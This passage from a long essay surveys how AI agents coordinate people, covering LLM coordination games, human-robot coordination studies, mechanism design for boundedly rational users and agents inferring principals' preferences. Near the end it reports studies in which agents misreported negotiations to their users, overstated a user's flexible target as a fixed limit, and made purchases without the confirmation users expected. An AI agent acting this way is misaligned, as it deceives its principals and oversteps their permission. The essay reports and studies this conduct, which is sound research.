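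GPT-4 is also an old model, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this result. Later models differ widely from one another. In repeated play between models, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on six coordination games and found coordination rates from 62% to 85%. Affonso treats the narrow range as a sign of shared competence, but models can score similarly without scoring well. The rates are also hard to interpret because one of the games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, and no people took part.

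Communication has not affected models the way it affected people in the stag hunt. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models that exchanged messages coordinated worse in the Battle of the Sexes, though messages helped in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran the Battle of the Sexes fewer times to save computing costs. Players in that game also have a reason to use messages to insist on the outcome they prefer, whereas players in a stag hunt do not.

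Models can also fail by reacting too much. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of models with groups of people in a game where each player picks a number and the group tries to reach a target sum. The models overreacted and kept switching. If five players are 20 short of the target and each adds 4, they reach it, but if each adds 20, they overshoot by 80. Each player therefore has to judge how much the others will correct, and a model that has learned this from copies of itself may misjudge a group of people.

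### Kitchens, cups and traffic lights

Researchers saw that problem in cooperative games before language models could play them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a test based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but with a simulated human they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly, and the better agents gained mainly by adapting to their partner's play.

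*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes one such failure. In its example, an agent has trained only with partners that make onion soup, the efficient recipe. When a person tries to cook tomato soup, the agent spoils the person's plan. The person may dislike onions, so the agent has misjudged what its partner wants, and predicting mistakes more accurately would not help.

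A newer study with the same game, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), offers a way to check for such errors without questioning the agent. The study's agent predicts how the kitchen will look a moment later, and the partner's position in that prediction shows what the agent expects the partner to do.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, measured the effect of a wrong prediction when a person and a physical robot arm worked together to stack five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. One version of the robot applied the quantal response formula to these averages, so it expected people to favour the unstable tower.

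Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot often reached for a cup that the person needed, then had to stop and plan a new movement. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". A second version of the robot used a model that allows for risk aversion and predicted the stable tower. People finished faster with that version, and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

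Only ten people took part, and the researchers recorded one final trial with each version, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the case shows that a robot can expect the wrong tower when people do something as reasonable as giving up just one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of collapse.

Kwon and colleagues also considered an automated car that wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver who is approaching a yellow light. They asked 30 people what they would do as the oncoming driver. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean paying for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop whether the chance of the light turning red was 95% or 5%, even though speeding up had the better average outcome at 5%.

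An automated car that expected drivers to follow the averages would wait for a driver who then stopped, which wastes a few seconds. The dangerous case is a driver who speeds up when stopping is clearly better, and the study examined that only in simulation. Its participants chose the worse option 7% of the time when the averages were far apart. Survey answers don't show how often real drivers run lights, but the car has almost no room for error. If the harm from a collision is 1,000 times the benefit of the time saved by turning, the car should turn only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the other driver will stop.

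Signals can reduce the need for such predictions. In Crawford's model of an intersection, drivers who cannot tell who should go first coordinate half the time, but with a traffic light they always do. A yellow light brings back some of the difficulty because it leaves the choice to the driver.

### Who pays when a plan fails halfway

When a plan fails, the people who did their part usually lose the most. Suppose an agent persuades 15 people in a weakest-link group of 16 to choose the highest effort, and the last person chooses the lowest. Each of the 15 earns 10 cents instead of the 70 cents they would have earned if everyone had chosen the lowest effort, so together they lose $9. The person who ignored the agent earns 70 cents either way.

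In a plan with a fixed order, a person's risk of wasted work also depends on when they act. Suppose the ten people who each do their part 95% of the time act one after another and stop at the first failure. The table shows how often each person's work is wasted, and how often an agent that assumes 99% reliability expects it to be.

| Place in the order | Work wasted | What the agent expects |
|---|---|---|
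| First | 35% | 9% |
| Fifth | 18% | 5% |
| Ninth | 3% | 1% |
| Tenth | 0% | 0% |

If the agent tells the first person that the risk is 9%, that person may agree to something they would have refused at 35%. Having everyone act at once would spread the risk evenly but waste more work in total. When such a plan fails, an average of nearly nine people have done their part for nothing, compared with about four when people act in order and stop at the first failure.

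The agent can also be the one that drops out. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A partner who expected the cooperation to last would have lost out in the final round, with no rounds left in which to respond.

An agent that sets the order in which people act can put its own principal last. If the plan fails, the principal misses out on the benefits but wastes no work. If the firm that runs the agent counts only the principal's wasted effort, it will record none, no matter how many others worked for nothing.

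## Rules and markets designed for idealised users

An AI agent that coordinates people may set the rules they act under, for instance by running an auction or assigning pupils to schools. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules when people know things the designer doesn't, such as what an item is worth to them. The designer predicts how people will act under each possible rule and picks the rule with the best predicted outcome. If the designer overestimates how rational people are, the chosen rule can work badly.

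Strategy-proof rules let people report the truth without guessing how far ahead anyone else is thinking, which makes these rules seem like the safest choice. However, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that participants may not recognise the truthful strategy, trust it or follow it.

### The cost of a mistaken bid

In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid determines whether you win, but not what you pay if you do. Bidding more than the item is worth to you can only change the result by making you win at too high a price, while bidding less can only change it by making you lose when you could have won for less than the item is worth to you. Your best bid is therefore what the item is worth to you.

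Suppose a person values the item at 50, and a rival values it at 55 and bids 55. If the person bids 50, the rival wins, pays 50 and gains 5. If the person bids 60 by mistake, they win, pay 55 and lose 5. The rival misses out on the gain of 5, and the seller gets 55 instead of 50. Together the three are 5 worse off, because the item goes to someone who values it less.

A refused offer hurts both the agent that made it and the person who refused it. Here, an operator that sells the item, or takes a share of the price, profits from the mistake. The table shows how bidding 60 instead of 50 changes each side's result for three values of the rival.

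| Rival's value and bid | Person | Rival | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| 70 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

If the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, overbidding costs the person 0.5 and the rival 4.5 on average, while the seller gains 4.5. The person is worse off in only one auction in ten, so experience gives them little reason to stop.

Bidding too low has the opposite effect on the seller. On average, a bid of 40 still costs the person 0.5, but the seller loses 5.5 and the rival gains 5.5. Whether an operator gains from people's mistakes therefore depends on whether they bid too high or too low more often.

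### How often people misplay

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared auction formats in the laboratory. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes how the researchers could tell whether people bid truthfully. Each participant knew what a virtual prize was worth to them in dollars, and the winner received that amount minus the price. Some participants played 30 second-price auctions, and others played 30 ascending auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left.

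Ascending and second-price auctions should give the same result, because deciding when to drop out of an ascending auction amounts to choosing a bid. In one experiment, the price in ascending auctions matched the theoretical prediction, the second-highest value, 76% of the time. In second-price auctions it did so at most 20% of the time, and prices were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds. Several later experiments have found the same difference.

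Most bidding mistakes in second-price auctions favour the seller. In auctions that Kagel and Levin ran in 1993, 62% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 8% were below it. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examines those data and finds that experience did not change how often people overbid. The auctions still became more efficient, meaning that items tended to go to people who valued them more, apparently because bidders came to overbid by similar amounts.

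This kind of efficiency gain can hide the cost to bidders. If both people in the example overbid by 10, the rival wins, as with truthful bids, but pays 60 for an item worth 55. An operator that checked only whether the right person won would miss that the winner lost 5 and the seller collected 10 more than it should have.

A more accurate model of the bidders would not necessarily help them, either. An operator would have a reason to switch to an ascending auction if it wanted the item to go to whoever valued it most, but to keep the sealed bids if it wanted the most revenue.

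People also misreport their preferences in matching systems, where the stakes can be much higher. The American clearinghouse for medical graduates advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, and in simulations an applicant has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by ranking them differently. Yet Li reports that 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful list. In an experiment that paid medical students to use the same algorithm, 23% did so. A lack of education or motivation can hardly explain these results.

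Some applicants to degree programmes in Hungary and to graduate psychology programmes in Israel ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. An applicant who qualifies for both loses the scholarship by ranking them this way, and another applicant may get it. These rankings are clearer evidence of mistakes than survey answers, which may be wrong, or other odd rankings, which may reflect unusual tastes.

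Some people may misreport because they don't believe what they have been told, and they can have good reason not to. Before economists reformed the medical clearinghouse, it wrongly told applicants that they could not gain by misreporting. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were honest mistakes, but an applicant can't easily tell whether an assurance is correct. Many people also use a school-matching system only once, so they cannot learn from experience.

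### Rules with an obvious best strategy

In 2017, Li proposed a stricter standard that explains why ascending auctions might be easier. Suppose the item is worth 50 to you and the price has reached 30. Quitting pays zero and staying in until 50 pays zero at worst, so you can see that staying is right without considering what the other bidders might do. Once the price passes 50, quitting still pays zero and staying can only lose money. To repeat the mistake in the example, the person would have to stay in at 51, 52 and every price up to 55.

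A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever another strategy first departs from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if being truthful is obviously dominant for everyone. The second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof. For a bidder who values the item at 50, the worst result of bidding 50 is winning nothing, while the best result of bidding 60 is winning the item for almost nothing. A bid of 50 would have won at the same price, but bidders have to work that out by considering their rivals' possible bids one at a time.

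People can also recognise an obviously dominant strategy without trusting or understanding the rest of the system. As part of a 2017 sale of radio spectrum, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. Complex software checked which of up to 3,000 stations could share channels without interference, and most stations could not verify that it worked properly. But each station received a series of falling offers and could quit at any time to stay on the air. It could see that quitting was best once the offer fell below what its rights were worth to it.

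The experiments support ascending auctions more clearly than they support the explanation that these auctions work because they are obviously strategy-proof. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched it applied as a price clock rose. This auction is not obviously strategy-proof, since each person still makes a single bid, yet adding the clock removed about half of the difference in mistakes between second-price and ascending auctions. Letting people bid as the price rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when their rivals dropped out accounted for nearly all the rest.

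Zhang's explanation is that a clock prompts people to compare bids that are close together. Suppose you value an item at $3.50, bids must be in whole dollars, and nobody wins if there is a tie. Your best bid is $4. Comparing it with $7 involves three cases, because the two bids give different results if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Comparing it with $5 involves only the case where the highest rival bid is $4. You can find the best bid by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring one. Zhang acknowledges that people may instead have learned from the clock's feedback.

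An obviously strategy-proof rule can still require too much foresight. In Zhang's chess example, if White has a winning strategy, following it is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but no human player could find it. The standard doesn't require people to reason about what others will do, but it assumes that they can plan all of their own later moves.

### What simpler rules give up

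When a single item is for sale, a simple auction can still be efficient. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) explains that the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof and gives the item to the person who values it most.

*On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) describes a 2017 result that no obviously strategy-proof rule can always allocate several items in the most valuable way, even when each bidder values a bundle at the sum of its items' separate values. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) reports that a family of clock-like auctions performs quite poorly on several allocation problems, compared with what ordinary strategy-proof rules can achieve.

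Matching systems involve a similar trade-off. Designers usually want a stable match, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that stable matching rules are not, in general, obviously strategy-proof.

These comparisons assume that people play the rules correctly, so they can make a complex rule look better than it is. If a complex rule would create a surplus of 100 with truthful reports but creates only 85 with the reports people actually make, a simple rule that reliably creates 90 is the better choice.

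A designer can sometimes keep a complex rule and explain it differently. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes describing the rule to each applicant in two steps. First, the system works out a menu of places the applicant could have, and the applicant's own list cannot affect this menu. Then the applicant gets the place on the menu that they ranked highest. This description makes it easy to see why a truthful list is best. Like the clock display, it changes what people see without changing their incentives.

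### Rules designed by AI

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of neural networks to design rules. It describes RegretNet, a system that learns who should win an auction and what they should pay to maximise the seller's revenue. RegretNet can handle sales of several items, for which nobody has found the best rule by hand.

RegretNet's training penalises any auction in which a bidder could gain by misreporting. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) point out in *The AI Economist* that when an auction makes truthful bidding optimal, its designer doesn't need to model how bidders learn to behave. But RegretNet then assumes idealised users. It calculates expected revenue from truthful bids, so its training doesn't show how the auction would perform if people bid as they do in the laboratory. Bidders would probably find the best strategy even harder to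 recognise than in a second-price auction, because a neural network sets the prices.

Other automated methods allow people to misreport but assume they do it perfectly. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a procedure that scores each candidate rule by finding an approximate equilibrium of the game the rule creates and calculating the outcome at that equilibrium.

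Language models can now write the rules. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) has a model write human-readable rules and then improves them by repeated selection. Such rules are easier to check and explain than a neural network, but the selection relies on computed scores rather than trials with users. In *LLM Economist*, a 2025 project, one language model proposes tax schedules and others play the taxpaying workers, using personas based on US census data. No published study seems to have tested a language model's rules on people.

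Simulated workers are a poor substitute for such a test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) checked whether language models reproduce the decline in people's contributions to a public goods game. Of the 11 models with complete results, only one did, while seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start and three ended where they began. Contributions from a simple formula representing people who cooperate when others do fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, much as people's do. A rule that depended on continued generosity could therefore succeed with most of these models and fail with people.

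A designer who tests a rule on simulated customers might also make the opposite mistake and reject a rule that would help human ones. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market in which experts know what treatment a customer needs but the customer does not. One rule required experts to charge for the treatment they provided. In theory, this leads to honest treatment, because customers can choose an expert who earns the same profit on either treatment and so has no reason to pick the wrong one. The simulated customers mostly judged experts by how low their prices were, and in repeated play the rule did no better than having no rule. Its effects were less reliable than in earlier experiments with people, and frequently reversed.

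### Designs trained on rational players and on people

Two approaches to training a rule designer have been tested with people. One uses simulated players that learn to maximise their own rewards, and the other uses neural networks that imitate recorded human play.

The AI Economist took the first approach. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses for income, while an AI planner set their tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learned through reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn rewards. A 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, states that it considers only rational behaviour. In the 2020 version's simulation, the AI's taxes scored 16% higher than the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula on a measure that multiplies equality by productivity.

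The 2020 version also included tests with just over 100 online participants, who earned real money. On the same measure, the AI's schedule performed about as well as Saez's formula. On a second measure, which gave more weight to poorer participants, it did significantly better than every alternative. The absence of the 16% advantage in these tests is weak evidence that the design transferred badly, because the schedule Zheng and colleagues tried on people had only been competitive with Saez's formula in simulation.

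People were less productive than the simulated workers, and some blocked others' access to materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers had to remove trading from the game because no version of the trading screen was usable enough, and they cut the income thresholds for each tax rate to a third. They also excluded 14 of 125 games in which the group produced very little. Connection problems probably explain some of those games, but the exclusions could also have removed the groups whose members obstructed each other most. The study did not test a design trained on human behaviour, so it can't show how much people lost because of the assumption of rationality.

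*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI trained with imitations of people to one trained with simulated players who maximised their own returns. Each AI wrote a rule for dividing the proceeds of an investment game, and aimed to win the players' votes. Groups of four people played the game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Whatever the players put into a common fund grew by 60%, and the AI's rule then divided it.

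After 736 people tried a rule trained on human behaviour and one trained on rational players, 57.2% voted for the human-trained rule. The rule trained on rational players paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players the rule was meant to favour. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well, and 71 of 148 people chose the human-trained rule. Without those 148 votes, support for the human-trained rule rises to about 60%.

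This is good evidence that training on human data can matter, but it doesn't show why. A purely self-interested player would also stop paying into a fund that gave little back, so the second AI may have failed for a reason other than expecting too much self-interest. For example, the simulated players may have learned in a different way than people do.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) later tested a human-trained design on a harder problem. Their game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule shares out some of the pool among four players, who can keep what they get or return part of it. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 and never recovers once it is empty.

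Simple rules did badly. When everyone received an equal share, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. When shares depended on what each player had returned, anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded, and no game ended with all four players still taking part. An AI trained on imitations of people produced about 150% more surplus than the better of these rules and divided it more equally. It withheld payments from people who returned nothing, usually for only a few rounds, then made them a generous offer.

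The researchers then wrote a simple rule that worked similarly. It gives equal shares a weight of (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool, and gives the rest of the weight to shares based on past returns. Equal shares get 10% of the weight when the pool is 90% full and 64% when it is 98% full. With people, this rule produced about as much surplus as the AI and less inequality. A retrained AI later achieved a somewhat higher surplus, but players still preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand.

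Koster and colleagues did not test a design trained on rational players, so their results show that designs trained on human players can work, but not that one trained on rational players would have failed. The direct evidence for such a failure still comes from the 2022 votes.

### Checks before launch

Before launching a rule, a designer should recalculate its results using the mistakes people are known to make, with a separate figure for each party. In the second-price example, total surplus falls by only 0.5 on average, which hides that the rival loses nine times as much as the person who made the mistake.

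A designer choosing between auction formats may be able to narrow them down cheaply by using language models as bidders. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that differences between formats tend to go in the same direction for models as for people. But models are sensitive to presentation, as *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) finds for simpler bidding interfaces, and a ranking of formats doesn't show how many people will make a costly mistake.

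Simulated players trained on human data should have to predict how people will behave under a rule that was not in that data, as those of Koster and colleagues did for the simple sharing rule. A new rule can change behaviour in ways that old data do not cover. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the problem as circular, since designers need a good model of people to find a good rule but need people to use the rule before they can model them. One solution they describe is to alternate between modelling people and redesigning the rule. In one project, about seven cycles of collecting votes, training simulated players and redesigning the rule produced one that people preferred to strong human-designed alternatives.

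The final trial should use people who have never seen the rule, with real money at stake and the same instructions that users will get. If people will use the rule only once, their first attempt is the result that matters. If they will use it often, the trial should run long enough to show whether they improve. In another experiment by Koster and colleagues, the surplus grew over three successive games under the retrained AI but shrank under the rule based on past returns. The analysis should include people who time out or give up, because real users will do the same.

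It is also worth paying some testers to exploit the rule, because a designer who prepares only for honest mistakes would underestimate people who set out to manipulate it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that rules learned from ordinary human play have no guaranteed protection against such people, and that participants may even change their behaviour during data collection to influence the final design.

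## When an agent reads its principal's mistakes as wishes

An agent that bargains for someone must understand both its principal and the other side accurately. Few people list everything they want before handing over a purchase, so the agent has to infer the rest. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), language-model agents infer preferences from prompts, earlier context, demographic information and past behaviour. Past behaviour includes mistakes, and an agent that assumes its principal chooses well will take slips and habits for preferences and bargain for the wrong thing. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o inferred preferences much as people do, by treating the chooser as rational, so language models may well start from that assumption.

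### What one choice reveals

Suppose a person once chose fast delivery over a lower price, and an agent now has to negotiate their next order. If the person cares more about speed, the fast option was worth 1 unit more to them than the cheap one. If they care more about price, it was worth 1 unit less. Before seeing the choice, the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely.

Under the logit formula, a person who cares more about speed picks fast delivery with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)). A person who cares more about price picks it by mistake with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λ)). These two probabilities add up to 1, so with an even prior Bayes' rule gives

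P(speed matters more | picked fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)).

With λ = 5, the agent puts the chance of a slip at 0.7%, so it is 99% sure that speed matters more. With λ = 0.5, it puts that chance at 38% and is only 62% sure.

Both agents think the person probably cares more about speed than price. Suppose a seller offers fast delivery at a premium, which would leave the person 1 better off if speed matters more and 3 worse off if price does. Accepting makes sense only if the agent is more than 75% sure that speed matters more. The first agent is that sure and accepts, while the second declines. If the original choice was a mistake, the first agent has left its principal 3 worse off, and the seller keeps the premium.

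The first agent also sees no reason to check. If a wrong guess about an ordinary order is a loss of 1 to the principal, this agent expects guessing to lose the principal 0.007, while the second expects 0.38. If the time and trouble of answering a question are a loss of 0.1, only the second agent asks, because only it expects guessing to lose the principal more than that.

Seeing more choices makes the agent less likely to infer the wrong preference, but the improvement is slow. A person who prefers low prices and has a true λ of 0.5 picks fast delivery 38% of the time, and picks it in at least two of three orders 32% of the time. When that happens, an agent that assumes λ = 5 is at least 99% sure that the person prefers fast delivery. An agent with the correct λ also gets the preference wrong, but it is 62% sure after two fast orders out of three and 82% sure after all three.

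### Guessing too high and guessing too low

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an agent misjudges how reliably people's feedback reflects what they value. Simulated people gave feedback on routes through a grid, and an agent inferred from it which squares they valued. Overestimating this reliability led to much worse decisions when people were error-prone, while underestimating it did comparatively little harm.

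Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the difference. If the person never errs, their true preferences explain their choices at least as well as any others, whatever λ the agent assumes. A low λ then makes the agent less certain but doesn't mislead it about what the person wants. If the person does err, the probability of the mistaken choice under their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises, so a high λ leads the agent to rule out those preferences. They therefore advise guessing a low λ when no good estimate is available.

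That advice has an exception when the agent chooses what to ask. In one simulation, simulated people compared two routes far more reliably than they demonstrated a route themselves. An agent that assumed the same moderate precision for both tasks underrated the comparisons and chose its questions badly. Even when people were equally precise at both, comparisons revealed more than demonstrations at low precision, and less at high precision. A careless person can get a demonstration wrong in many ways that reveal little, but an agent can pick two options whose comparison will be informative. An agent may therefore learn more about a careless shopper from one well-chosen question than from watching another purchase.

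Ghosal and colleagues also estimated real people's precision by telling them what to aim for and recording how well they did. These estimates improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. They helped most when the agent could choose its questions. Only seven people took part. The method also needs people to pursue an assigned goal as they would their own, which the researchers acknowledge may be hard to arrange.

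A wrong λ may matter little if the agent sees enough choices and is free to shrink the preferences it infers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person is noisy but unbiased, misjudging the noise only rescales the inferred preferences. An agent that assumes λ = 5 for someone whose λ is 0.5 can explain the same choices by concluding that every preference is a tenth as strong, and it would still get the trade-off between speed and price right. But the agent in the delivery example had only one choice and a fixed gap of 1, and the agent in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues had only five pieces of feedback.

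### Habits are harder than slips

A lower λ protects against slips because they tend to cancel out, but habits do not. Suppose a shop's website pre-selects fast delivery, and a person leaves it selected for ten orders in a row. An agent with λ = 0.5 treats these as ten separate choices in favour of speed and becomes 99% sure that the person prefers it, as sure as the other agent was after one order.

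An agent that knew about the habit would learn much less from those orders. Suppose people who prefer fast delivery always leave it selected, while people who prefer the cheap option change the selection only 10% of the time. Someone in the second group would leave fast delivery selected ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the agent should be only 74% sure that speed matters more. A single switch to cheap delivery would show that the person prefers the cheap option.

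Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such biases in simulation, where they could know a person's true preferences. An agent that treated biased people as if they made only random errors sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a person heads for a small reward because they look too few steps ahead to see a larger one. The agent concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

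When the agent had the right model of the bias, though, it could learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into the same gap, whatever they wanted, so the agent learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise, so the agent learned roughly half of what there was to learn about their preferences.

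Knowing the type of bias, even without its strength, was often enough for the agent to do better than it did by assuming random noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that adjusting λ alone helped with short-sighted people but not with people who were too optimistic about their chances, and it often did much worse than knowing the bias. These results come from small artificial worlds, and a real principal may have several biases that nobody has described.

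### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent cannot learn both its principal's biases and preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is what the person wants and *p* is a planner, the process that turns wants into actions. The agent sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

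A principal who always picks fast delivery may want speed and choose well, may want low prices and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or may want neither and pick the fast option anyway. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the agent cannot tell which is right by observing more of it. Any set of wants fits any behaviour if the agent can assume whatever it likes about how the principal turns wants into choices. Without further assumptions, whatever the agent does, there is some set of wants under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

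When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that preferring simple explanations does not help identify what a person wants. Reversing both the person's wants and the way they turn wants into actions leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's true wants and their exact opposite are about equally simple. Another of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they do at every moment, which Armstrong describes in a talk as "humans are fully rational". An agent that relied on simplicity could therefore overestimate its principal's rationality.

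Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker where they conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones because it has to describe every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A complicated account could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if the person's wants and biases really produce it. The same reasoning would also count against using a preference for simple theories to find the laws of physics, which are complicated too. Even with this objection, simplicity does not help the agent rule out the reversed explanation, which is still about as simple as the true one.

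An agent's failure to tell mistakes from wishes matters much more when the mistakes are its principal's than when they are a counterpart's. An agent pricing the bicycle needs to know how many buyers will refuse $190, but not whether they refuse out of principle or by mistake. To serve the owner, though, it has to know which of the owner's choices to imitate and which to correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes and so must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two sets of candidate assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the person is close to optimal, and the other adds that the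 agent knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. With the second set, the agent can learn the person's errors on those tasks and allow for them on the others.

Learning a simulated person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned so inexactly that its errors outweighed the benefit. Assuming a specific bias can also mislead an agent. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. An agent that assumes the student favors short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

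### What questions can fix

The same argument applies when the agent asks the principal, because an answer is also behaviour. Asking helps only if people can say roughly what they want, which is a reasonable assumption for something like delivery speed. How much it helps depends on how the agent weighs the answer against past choices. Suppose people answer this question correctly 95% of the time (λ = 3), and the person who once picked fast delivery says that price matters more. An agent that assumed λ = 0.5 for the original choice becomes 92% sure that price matters more. An agent that assumed λ = 5 overrules the answer and remains 88% sure that speed matters more.

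The agent also has to know what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The paper's method looks for features that vary widely, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with a physical robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or with no guidance. However, the method treats consistency as a sign of care, so it would probably miss a habit such as always leaving fast delivery selected.

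Language models often fail to notice that they need to ask the user. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish when a user's stated preferences settle what to do and when they do not. *ShopSimulator* (2026) attributes about 9% of one model's errors in personalised shopping to confusing what a shopper needs now with what they prefer in the long run.

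Even a correct guess about taste may not justify a purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees after interviews of less than ten minutes, without asking anyone to approve a deal. One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned, which a request for confirmation would have prevented.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people act as shoppers and decide how far an agent could go in each case. They mostly judged that the agent should confirm first. The 16 models in the study often bought anyway, even when a product suited the shopper poorly or when the model itself had reported that important information was missing. Confirming every purchase would avoid this but would hand much of the work back to the principal. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of a person's decisions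 predicted that person's limits fairly well, with a median score of 0.79, but limits learned for clothes did not carry over to hotels.

Confirmation also depends on the agent reporting accurately. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had the user's preferences written into their prompts. Consulting raised payouts by 13.7% on average, and a conversation at the start produced about half of that gain on its own. But the agents misreported the negotiation to their users in 13% of runs, ranging from 1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The users could not see the negotiation, so they might approve a deal because of a false report.

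The agents also presented a user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit in 17% of runs, compared with 3% when no user was present. One user had called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted, so the study can't show how well consultation works with people who are unsure or mistaken.

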